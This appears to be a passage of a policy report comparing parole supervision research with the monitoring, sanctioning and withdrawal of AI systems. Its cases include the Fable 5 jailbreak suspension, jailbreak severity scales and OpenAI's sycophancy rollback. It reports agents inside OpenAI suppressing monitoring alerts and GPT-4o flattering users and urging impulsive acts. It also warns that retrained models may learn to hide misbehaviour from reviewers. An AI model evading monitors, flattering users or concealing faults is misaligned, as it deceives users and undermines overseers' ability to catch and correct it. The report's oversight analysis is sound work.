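Lighter supervision frees officers' time, but extra meetings and drug tests for high-risk people appear to be a poor use of it. Hyatt and Barnes recommended treatment instead, particularly cognitive behavioural therapy. In the 14-site trial, people in California and Texas who took part in counselling, work, community service or restitution reoffended 10 to 20 percent less. But the trial did not randomly assign them to these activities, so they may have been the people most ready to change.

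### Shorter supervision, or none

Kansas went further than Philadelphia by ending post-release supervision for people convicted of minor offences who had gone to prison for breaking a technical condition of their probation. Ryan Sakoda's *Abolish or Reform?* compares them with people convicted of similar offences whom the reform did not affect. According to the summary of his findings in *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* (Brinkman, Jordan and Neal, 2026), the reform substantially reduced returns to prison, did not increase returns for new convictions, and narrowed the racial gap in returns.

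Part of the fall was automatic, because nobody can go back to prison for breaking a rule that no longer exists. The finding on new convictions is more informative, but Kansas did not choose the group at random, and a measure based on returns to prison misses crimes that police never detect or that courts punish in other ways. The people affected were also low-level offenders, so the result cannot be extended to people with violent records.

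Brinkman and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Illinois. On 6 December 2022 the state cut supervision after prison from 12 months to six for people convicted of its two least serious classes of felony. The term stayed at 12 months for the next two classes up, which gave the researchers a comparison group.

| Returned to prison within a year | Released June to December 2022 | Released January to June 2023 |
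|---|---|---|
| Less serious felonies (term cut to six months) | 22.2% | 15.2% |
| More serious felonies (term still 12 months) | 20.6% | 22.4% |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the reform was estimated to lower returns to prison by about 10 percentage points. Fewer technical revocations accounted for nearly all of the drop. Returns for new crimes did not change significantly, and court records from Cook County, which includes Chicago, showed no sign of an increase in crime.

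That is a little surprising, since the reform left more people free to commit crimes. Brinkman and colleagues suggest that supervision may raise the number of new charges, either because police detect more crime or because the rules make it harder to keep a legal job, for instance by requiring appointments with an officer during working hours.

North Carolina provides evidence on the other side. In 2011 the state began to require nine months of supervision for lower-level prisoners, who had previously been released without any. Banan and Macdonald found that returns to prison within a year rose by 15 percentage points, and about a quarter of the people newly under supervision went back for breaking a condition. But returns for new convictions fell. Supervision may have prevented some crimes, or sending people back to prison may have kept them from committing new ones. Rose's study of the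 state's probation reform fits the second explanation, because arrests rose slightly when judges revoked probation less often.

The evidence is much more consistent on violations than on crime. Every study that increased supervision and counted violations found more violations or more people in custody because of them. Where crime fell, the reduction was modest and may have come from locking people up rather than watching them.

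### What changes when the subject is software

Parole officers usually learn about a breach after it has happened. A program that checks an AI agent's actions can hold back an action before it takes effect, so watching an AI system more closely can prevent harm in a way that more parole office visits cannot.

Suppose the retailer's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor blocks 90 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. Each day it would block nine harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones. A person who needs two minutes to review each blocked action could review them all in less than four hours. But if the retailer rolled the agent back whenever the monitor blocked an action, it would do so within a day.

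Only one flag in 12 is correct. That rate would be hard to defend as grounds for prison, but it is tolerable here because each mistake delays a single action. The harm from false alarms therefore depends mostly on the response to them. Even small responses add up if they affect customers, as when the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked harmless requests.

A monitor can stop only what it detects, and only while it is running. Agents inside OpenAI suppressed monitoring alerts, which is a reason not to depend on monitoring alone.

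Developers can also fix the faults they find, often for every user at once. This helps only if they fix faults as fast as they find them and the fixes do not cause new ones.

Searching ordinary software more intensively can sharply increase the number of flaws on record. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs, the catalogue numbers given to publicly reported flaws, for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 according to another tracker. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the rise to people searching code with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4 percent. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a figure of 1 percent for flaws that AI discovered.

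The number of known software flaws doubled in a year because people looked harder, not because software became twice as dangerous. They found flaws that had often been there already, much as frequent drug tests find drug use that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But if 1.4 percent of known flaws are still exploited, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from about 670 to 1,400.

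Even that comparison is uncertain. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not report exploited flaws as a share of published ones, partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue catalogue numbers. Newly published flaws have also had less time to attract attackers.

For AI releases, the danger is a condition that counts the problems found but ignores how much testing it took to find them. Suppose two companies' models each have 200 undiscovered jailbreaks. One company finds 50 in 1,000 hours of testing, and the other finds eight in 100 hours. A rule that rolls back any model with more than 20 known jailbreaks would punish only the company that tested more, which would discourage testing. A regulator could avoid this by having the same outside testers spend equal time on each model, or by judging companies on how quickly they fix what they find.

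Most findings prove harmless, but ignoring them until somebody gets hurt would be a mistake. In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up deliberately vulnerable copies in seven countries to see what attackers would do. Attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks using eight flaws, six of them new, and the attackers stole database passwords and installed backdoors.

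Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams should decide what to fix first by looking at whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed the affected system is and what damage an attack would do. An overseer could sort AI findings the same way and reserve rollback for the few most serious. But the sorting needs good information. None of the eight OpenEMR flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws when Baines wrote, so none would have set off a rollback trigger tied to that list.

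## Do small, prompt sanctions work better than rare, severe ones?

Closer supervision uncovers more violations, so its effects depend heavily on how officers and judges respond to each one. Supporters of "swift, certain and fair" sanctions think a few days in jail straight after every violation changes behaviour more than a long prison term that comes late or never. They claim that such sanctions reduce crime, and also that they reduce imprisonment without increasing crime. The evidence for the second claim is considerably better.

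### Why certainty might matter more than severity

Suppose each violation on ordinary probation has a 5 percent chance of leading to revocation and 200 days in prison, an average penalty of ten days per violation. A judge who jails people for three days after every violation is much milder on average. But a person on ordinary probation has about a 60 percent chance of breaking ten rules without punishment, and learns each time that the rule does not matter. A person who is jailed for three days after the first violation learns right away that the rule does matter.

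The Pew Charitable Trusts cite evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, and that longer prison stays do not reduce reoffending more than shorter ones. In 2019, Pew found that sixteen states had capped the time a person could serve for a technical violation.

### HOPE in Hawaii

Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) in 2004. As CrimeSolutions describes it, the programme begins with a warning hearing, where a judge tells the probationer what will happen after any violation. The probationer then phones a hotline every day to find out whether a drug test is due. Tests happen four to six times a month at first, and less often after clean results. A failed test or missed appointment leads quickly to a hearing and usually a few days in jail, after which supervision resumes. Later violations bring somewhat longer stays,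 for example five days instead of three. People who keep failing must enter treatment, which reserves the limited places for those who can't stop on their own.

The first results strongly favored HOPE. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported in 2009 on a trial that randomly assigned 493 Honolulu probationers to HOPE or to ordinary probation. Within a year, police had arrested 21 percent of the HOPE group and 47 percent of the others. Judges revoked probation for 7 percent of the HOPE group and 15 percent of the others. By 2015, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018), 28 states, one Indian nation and one Canadian province had HOPE or a similar program.

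### The four-site trial

The institute, the research arm of the US Justice Department, then paid for a larger test in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Researchers randomly assigned 743 people to HOPE and 761 to probation as usual. Most were at high or medium risk of reoffending, and they had an average of 7.3 earlier arrests.

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
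| Any violation | 89% | 82% |
| Missed a visit to the officer | 30% | 44% |
| Failed to pay fees and fines | 11% | 18% |
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |

The last three differences were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a range for the true effect on arrests, from a 9-percentage-point reduction under HOPE to a 1-point increase. The trial's results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one close to the 26-point difference found in Hawaii.

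HOPE probationers averaged about 5.1 violations each, compared with 4.1 in the comparison group, and much of that gap probably came from the extra drug tests. They did keep more of their appointments, and officers would have noticed a missed appointment in either group. HOPE seems to have made people easier to supervise without making them less likely to commit crimes.

Poor implementation explains little of the disappointing result. The researchers scored the counties on 11 elements of the model, and each county met the lower of two standards on at least nine. But not all the counties chose high-risk people, and not all held hearings quickly, so the trial was a weaker test of speed than of certainty.

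Results also varied by site. CrimeSolutions reports significantly fewer arrests under HOPE in Arkansas and Texas, but more people with new convictions in Arkansas. With four sites and several outcomes, a few such results could easily be due to chance.

Delaware tested a similar idea in Decide Your Time, a programme for drug-using probationers that combined frequent tests with graduated sanctions. That trial was also randomised, and it too found no clear reduction in arrests.

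### What HOPE's defenders replied

In a reply to the four-site trial, the NYU Marron Institute pointed out that the counties imposed an average of more than ten days in jail per violation, while Hawaii had come to use two days for most. The counties also kept long lists of rules, and some jailed people for unpaid fees, which Hawaii never did. The evaluation included people from the program's first day, before probationers had any reason to believe the warnings, and the earliest entrants did much worse than later ones.

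The complaint about rules is strong. Someone with 60 conditions and a 1 percent monthly chance of breaking each would average 7.2 violations a year, which would mean 72 days in jail at ten days per violation. With ten conditions and two-day sanctions, the total would be 2.4 days. A programme that punishes every violation therefore needs a short list of rules, because it can't overlook breaches of pointless ones.

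Shorter sanctions would have greatly reduced jail time, but they probably would not have reduced crime. The institute argues that the severity of a sanction hardly affects how well it works. If so, cutting sanctions from ten days to two would have changed behaviour little. The best evidence that the programme could lower arrests is the difference between early and later entrants, which suggests that a mature programme might do better than the trial's average.

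The institute also defends the programme on drug use. It says that about 80 percent of heavy methamphetamine users in Hawaii's programme stopped using the drug, and it criticised the first report on the trial for leaving out drug use. In a 2020 article, Keith Humphreys and Beau Kilmer disputed the description of the trial as a failed replication of a way to reduce substance use. The final report on the trial did find significantly fewer positive drug tests in the HOPE group after 12 months, but that result comes from 149 people, about a tenth of the sample, who were interviewed and agreed to a mouth swab. CrimeSolutions reviewed the drug results in 2021 and still rated the programme as having no effect overall.

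HOPE probably reduces drug use among some people, and it gets more of them to appointments. Neither the Delaware trial nor the four-site trial supports the claim that it reduces crime in general.

### Less prison without more crime?

HOPE as tested also did not reduce imprisonment. Revocations were about as common as under ordinary probation, and the HOPE group spent somewhat more time locked up. States have had more success when they restricted what judges and parole boards could do. Pew collected several examples, though most have no proper comparison group.

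| State | Change | Reported result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, 2007 | 90-day cap on time served for violations by people convicted of nonviolent offences | 6.2 percent locked up for a new offence within a year, down from 7.9 percent | Similar people before and after |
| South Carolina, 2011 | Officers impose lesser sanctions without a hearing | 33 percent less likely to be locked up after a year | People starting supervision before and after |
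| Missouri, 2012 | 30 days off supervision for each month of compliance | Terms cut by 14 months on average, with no significant rise in reconvictions over two years | People released before and after |
| Texas, 2006 to 2008 | Average of 60 days in a treatment centre in place of prison | Parole revocations down 25 percent | Before-and-after count |

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a reform from the effects of other changes. Pew notes that South Carolina's violent and property crime rates both fell by more than 15 percent over five years, but crime was falling across much of the country at the time. In Louisiana, the two groups compared entered the system up to a decade apart.

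Some of the savings figures also need care. Pew reports that Louisiana's cap saved about 2,034 nights in custody and $17.6 million a year, or more than $8,600 a night. If the state had about 2,034 fewer people in custody at any time, the saving would be about $24 per person per night, which is far more believable.

The apparent effect of North Carolina's 2011 reforms depends on the comparison used. Pew credits them with a 50 percent fall in revocations, and adds that fewer people entered prison from probation for new felonies in 2016 than in 2013. Judging by those counts, the reforms do not appear to have increased crime, but Rose's study, which had a control group, found a small rise in arrests. The reforms may still have been worthwhile despite that rise.

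Washington State combined quick responses to violations with a cap on confinement, which a 2012 law set at three days for low-level violations. An evaluation found that people under the new system spent fewer days locked up and reoffended less. The evaluation compared statistically matched people, which is better than a plain count but can miss differences that the records do not show.

Two later laws went further. Virginia's 2021 law generally bars jail for a first technical violation and allows at most 14 days for a second. New York's Less Is More Act, in full effect since March 2022, ended prison for many technical violations and capped most other stays at 30 days. Both laws started while the pandemic was still disrupting courts and prisons, so comparing them with earlier years would mix their effects with those of reopening. A study with a comparison group, like the Illinois study of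 shorter supervision, would be a better way to judge them.

On this evidence, states can lock up far fewer people for technical violations with little or no increase in crime. It is safer to assume a small increase than none, because one of the strongest studies found a small increase in North Carolina.

Consistent sanctions may also reduce ethnic disparities in punishment. According to the NYU Marron Institute, officials in Hawaii had been more likely to punish Native Hawaiians and Samoans than other people for the same violation, and the gap nearly disappeared once every violation brought the same response. Consistent sanctions would have done little to reduce disparities in North Carolina, where officers already treated people alike for the same violations.

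### Who learns from a sanction on an AI system?

A probationer who spends three days in jail can remember it the next time a test is due, but if the retailer in the earlier example switches off its customer-service agent for three days, the agent comes back unchanged. The pause helps only if somebody uses it to find and fix the fault, and meanwhile 50,000 customers go without the service.

The people who run an AI company can learn from a sanction, though. After the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Both effects reached every user at once, whereas a sanction on one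 probationer does not change everyone else on probation so directly.

Anthropic may have learned a narrow lesson. Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of the testing group FAR.AI have both tried to report jailbreaks to developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Anthropic now lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak on Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and publish it later. The company's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers still requires one and restricts publication. They attribute the difference to outside pressure over cybersecurity.

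The sanction on one company had also not changed practice across the industry by August, though two months is a short time in which to judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper had sent SpaceXAI a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply.

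Companies also make decisions differently from probationers. HOPE was designed largely for people who act on impulse and pay little attention to distant consequences, whereas a company has lawyers and accountants who can weigh a penalty against a profit. If ignoring a condition saves a company $1 million, a $10,000 fine will not stop it, even if the fine is certain and prompt. The idea that severity hardly matters is therefore one of the parts of the evidence on people that apply least well to companies. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, which holds larger penalties in reserve, fits companies better.

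If engineers retrain the model only on the breaches that reviewers catch, it may learn to avoid those breaches but keep committing the ones nobody noticed. At worst, it could learn to misbehave in ways that reviewers are less likely to see.

Copies also change how an overseer should count repetition. An agent that breaks a rule in one of every 100,000 conversations will break it about once every 100 days if it has 1,000 conversations a day, and ten times a day if it has a million. Sanctions that grow with the number of violations would reach the top of the scale almost immediately in the second case, although the agent is no worse. An overseer should look at the rate, and treat repetition as serious mainly when a fault returns after the company said it had fixed it.

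Other findings about people apply better to AI. Prompt, predictable sanctions got more probationers to their appointments, and employees who file logs and incident reports may respond similarly. Short rule lists matter at least as much when a program checks every rule automatically. Speed also matters for AI systems apart from deterrence, because a quick fix stops a fault from harming the next user. Only the method carries over from the research on revocation limits. The harm from no longer withdrawing systems over minor breaches depends on how well those breaches predict harm, which nobody has measured for AI.

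### A graduated scale for jailbreaks

The suspension of Fable 5 showed that graduated responses are hard to apply until people agree how serious a breach is. Anthropic therefore began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common severity scale for jailbreaks. The early draft, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which Anthropic published in July 2026, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

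Four days before Anthropic announced its plan, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its own scale. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) covers much of the same material.

| Anthropic's criterion | Low score | High score | Nearest CNAS criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts, with severe consequences | Unlocks |
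| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Partly diffusion |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public | Diffusion |

CNAS also asks whether a jailbreak lasts for one reply, a whole conversation or a long task that an agent carries out by itself.

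To grade a jailbreak on Anthropic's scale, an assessor scores it on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the level but never lower it, which is meant to reduce missed harms even though it causes some false alarms. They might raise it if the fault will take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous in combination with others.

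Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model into finding Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high on capability gain. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today scores zero, because attackers can already find the flaw with any scanner.

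Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for a single incident, because withdrawing one model does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the report that led to its suspension, so the scale would probably have put that jailbreak at or near the bottom. But as every company's models become more capable, a jailbreak of any one of them adds less to what attackers already have. Each could score low while the total danger rises, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damage they had seen before.

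The scale rates how severe a jailbreak is but leaves most of the response unspecified. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic says it would start deploying protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. CNAS goes further and lists steps for the government to match to the risk, from least to most restrictive: patching the jailbreak, making broader repairs to the safeguards, limiting access to people with verified identities, and cutting off the public. Under its proposal, a government body would also reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, so the developer would no longer be the only judge of what its model added.

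Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the severity scale for jailbreaks, but they say developers gain by understating severity, since companies like to advertise models that withstand attack. They want an independent organisation to receive and grade reports. Until it exists, they would let researchers appeal to an outside expert. A company could override the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

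*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, raises a different objection. Anthropic cites as a precedent the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. The newsletter points to research showing that fixing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than picking them at random. The scores leave out whether attackers are using a flaw and what an affected system controls. The jailbreak scale omits similar information. The same technique might make a shop's chatbot say something foolish and make an agent with access to a company's servers delete the company's data.

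The newsletter favours having an established standards group own the scale, and suggests a scoring project at OWASP, a software security organisation. Its author is a founding member of that project, but the argument doesn't depend on which group owns the scale. Few people would trust AI developers to grade their own violations, just as few would trust parolees to grade theirs.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put forward a newer proposal. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style rating that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A shared rating would make it less likely that every company invents its own, but it would not settle the critics' main complaint, because the forum's members build the models being rated.

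## Can a deployed AI system be withdrawn?

Most graduated scales end in withdrawal, and the threat is believable only if a developer or government can take a system away from its users. In four recent cases, a developer or government withdrew or paused a system. The US government made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release. OpenAI reversed an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 and paused work on its research models in September 2026. California took Cruise's driverless taxis off its roads in October 2023. The cases differ in how good the reasons were, how much loss the action caused, and what had to change before the system could return.

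### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public, with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations, which use it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

The company and the government already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials were also uneasy about Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials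 suspected of ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, it cut off a telecoms company's access soon after the government asked.

The dispute over Fable 5 began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

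| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | A programmer's test script loses access to Fable 5 |
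| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows Mythos 5 for approved US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Willison (2026) had a script greet Fable 5 about once a minute until Fable 5 returned an error. The shutdown was complete less than five hours after the letter arrived.

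Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, notes that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He had not ordered a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, a group it put at hundreds of millions of people.

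### The government's reasons

Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for the general public. Fable 5 was such a model behind a set of safeguards, so officials had good reason to take a hole in those safeguards more seriously than one in a weaker system's. An administration official told Axios that no rival model had passed the bar that Mythos set. Officials also believed that the workaround opened up the more advanced model's full cyberattack abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A White House official said in Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

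Officials were just as critical of the company's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". Several people told Fox Business that the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of Trump's new executive order on AI.

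The government may also have acted because it suspected that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a Semafor report of this suspicion, but Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. If officials did have evidence, a shutdown within hours was a reasonable precaution, because two or three weeks without one model would do far less harm than a successful attack on a bank or power grid.

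In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

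### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When it tested the examples in Amazon's report on other models, several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic says every model it tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

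Anthropic explained the hole by how it tunes the classifiers that screen each request. They are set to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and Anthropic believes Amazon's technique got into that margin but not past it. Before release, the US and British governments, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

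Anthropic had warned at launch that it suspected no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and on that basis it objected that such a standard would stop every developer's releases. If every model has some narrow jailbreak, every model breaks a rule against them, so the rule cannot separate the dangerous models from the rest. The fixed list of parole conditions has the same fault to a lesser degree.

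Anthropic also disputes the account of its conduct. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to release Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose. Investors had just valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed to go public. One outsider who read Amazon's report, the security executive Katie Moussouris, told Axios that she thought officials had greatly overreacted to its findings, though Anthropic had shared the report with her. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that was their view of the old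 safeguards, the case for the suspension is much weaker.

Anthropic's tests show that other models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's examples, but the same technique might have worked on harder targets that other models cannot handle. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, while officials say it exposed all of them. Since officials have not released their evidence, the most likely reading is that the jailbreak was minor and the suspension a false alarm, but outsiders have heard mainly Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

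### Whether the order was lawful

Congress wrote export-control law mainly for goods and technology that leave the country. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the Commerce Department had long held that remote use of software is not an export, and had published opinions to that effect in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress would give the department the power over remote access that Lutnick, in his letter, assumed it had. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to call the reply a release of the technology.

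On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied on the first night, but another developer might keep its model running and ask a court to block the order. The dispute over the government's power would then delay a withdrawal that was urgent.

Anthropic also got less procedural protection than a parolee, who gets notice and hearings. It received a letter without reasons and, by its account, only verbal evidence. An emergency can justify acting before a hearing, but the letter did not provide for one afterwards. To have the controls lifted, the company had to negotiate with the department that had imposed them.

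### The terms of return

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

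Returning the riskier version first makes sense if the danger depends on who is using it, because the government could check 100 organisations by name but not the public. Anthropic's partners abroad had to wait longer, and the company was still negotiating their access to Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Before Fable 5 could return, Anthropic added the classifier that stops nearly all uses of the reported technique. A user whose request it blocks gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The company also took on new duties toward the government:

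- giving officials early access to advanced models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before release
- notifying officials quickly when it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse
- sharing the safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently
- supplying its reports on attackers before it publishes them
- providing staff and computing power for government testing

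Anthropic also set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and began work with other companies on the jailbreak severity scale. These are process conditions on deployment, which Anthropic announced as commitments without stating a penalty for breaking them. They may prove more useful than the classifier, which stops one technique, because faster reporting would help with jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

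The classifier used in the repair also stops more harmless requests. In the days after the return, some users complained of restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The biology filters were unrelated to Amazon's report. Anthropic loosened them in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions in the company's tests.

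### Repair or revocation churn?

Fable 5 has been released, withdrawn and returned only once, and Anthropic changed it before its return, so "repair" is a better word than "churn" for now. But if other models could already find the same flaws, the repair prevented very little harm. It stopped Fable 5 from doing something that its replacement, Opus 4.8, could do without a jailbreak.

The shutdown may not have been necessary for the repair either. Anthropic could already send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so it could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity-related requests there while it trained the classifier, and left Fable 5 running for everything else. Neither side seems to have proposed this. Officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal within 90 minutes, and Anthropic spent the afternoon arguing that the problem was minor.

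Repeated suspensions could still follow, because Anthropic expects researchers to find many more small jailbreaks. If they found one a month and each led to an 18-day suspension, Fable 5 would be offline about 60 percent of the time. To avoid that, the government and the developers would have to agree beforehand on which jailbreaks are serious enough to end a release, an agreement they did not have in June.

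### OpenAI's reversal of a ChatGPT update

OpenAI carried out its best-known rollback without needing an order from outside the company. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

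*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence OpenAI had before it launched a new version of its model. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, so it followed the users' feedback over the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

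Trial users were poor judges of the model's flattery because people often enjoy being flattered, so their approval helped to hide the fault. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably pushed the model toward agreeing with people.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem in user feedback and its own monitoring. That night it removed much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which meant users lost only the update. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

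OpenAI then set new conditions for its launches, and the company itself decides whether it has met them. It promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the metrics are good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial stage for volunteers.

### California's suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then pulled forward 20 feet with her underneath (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

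Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, found that Cruise's staff meant to show regulators the full video, Fortune (2024) reported. In some meetings connection problems prevented this, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging aloud because they preferred to let the "video speak for itself". The firm concluded that Cruise had not set out to deceive anyone, and blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

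California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October, effective immediately. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, which amount to two complaints, that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The first complaint concerns a harm, while the second resembles a technical violation, though a serious one because the department relied on Cruise to learn what its cars had done.

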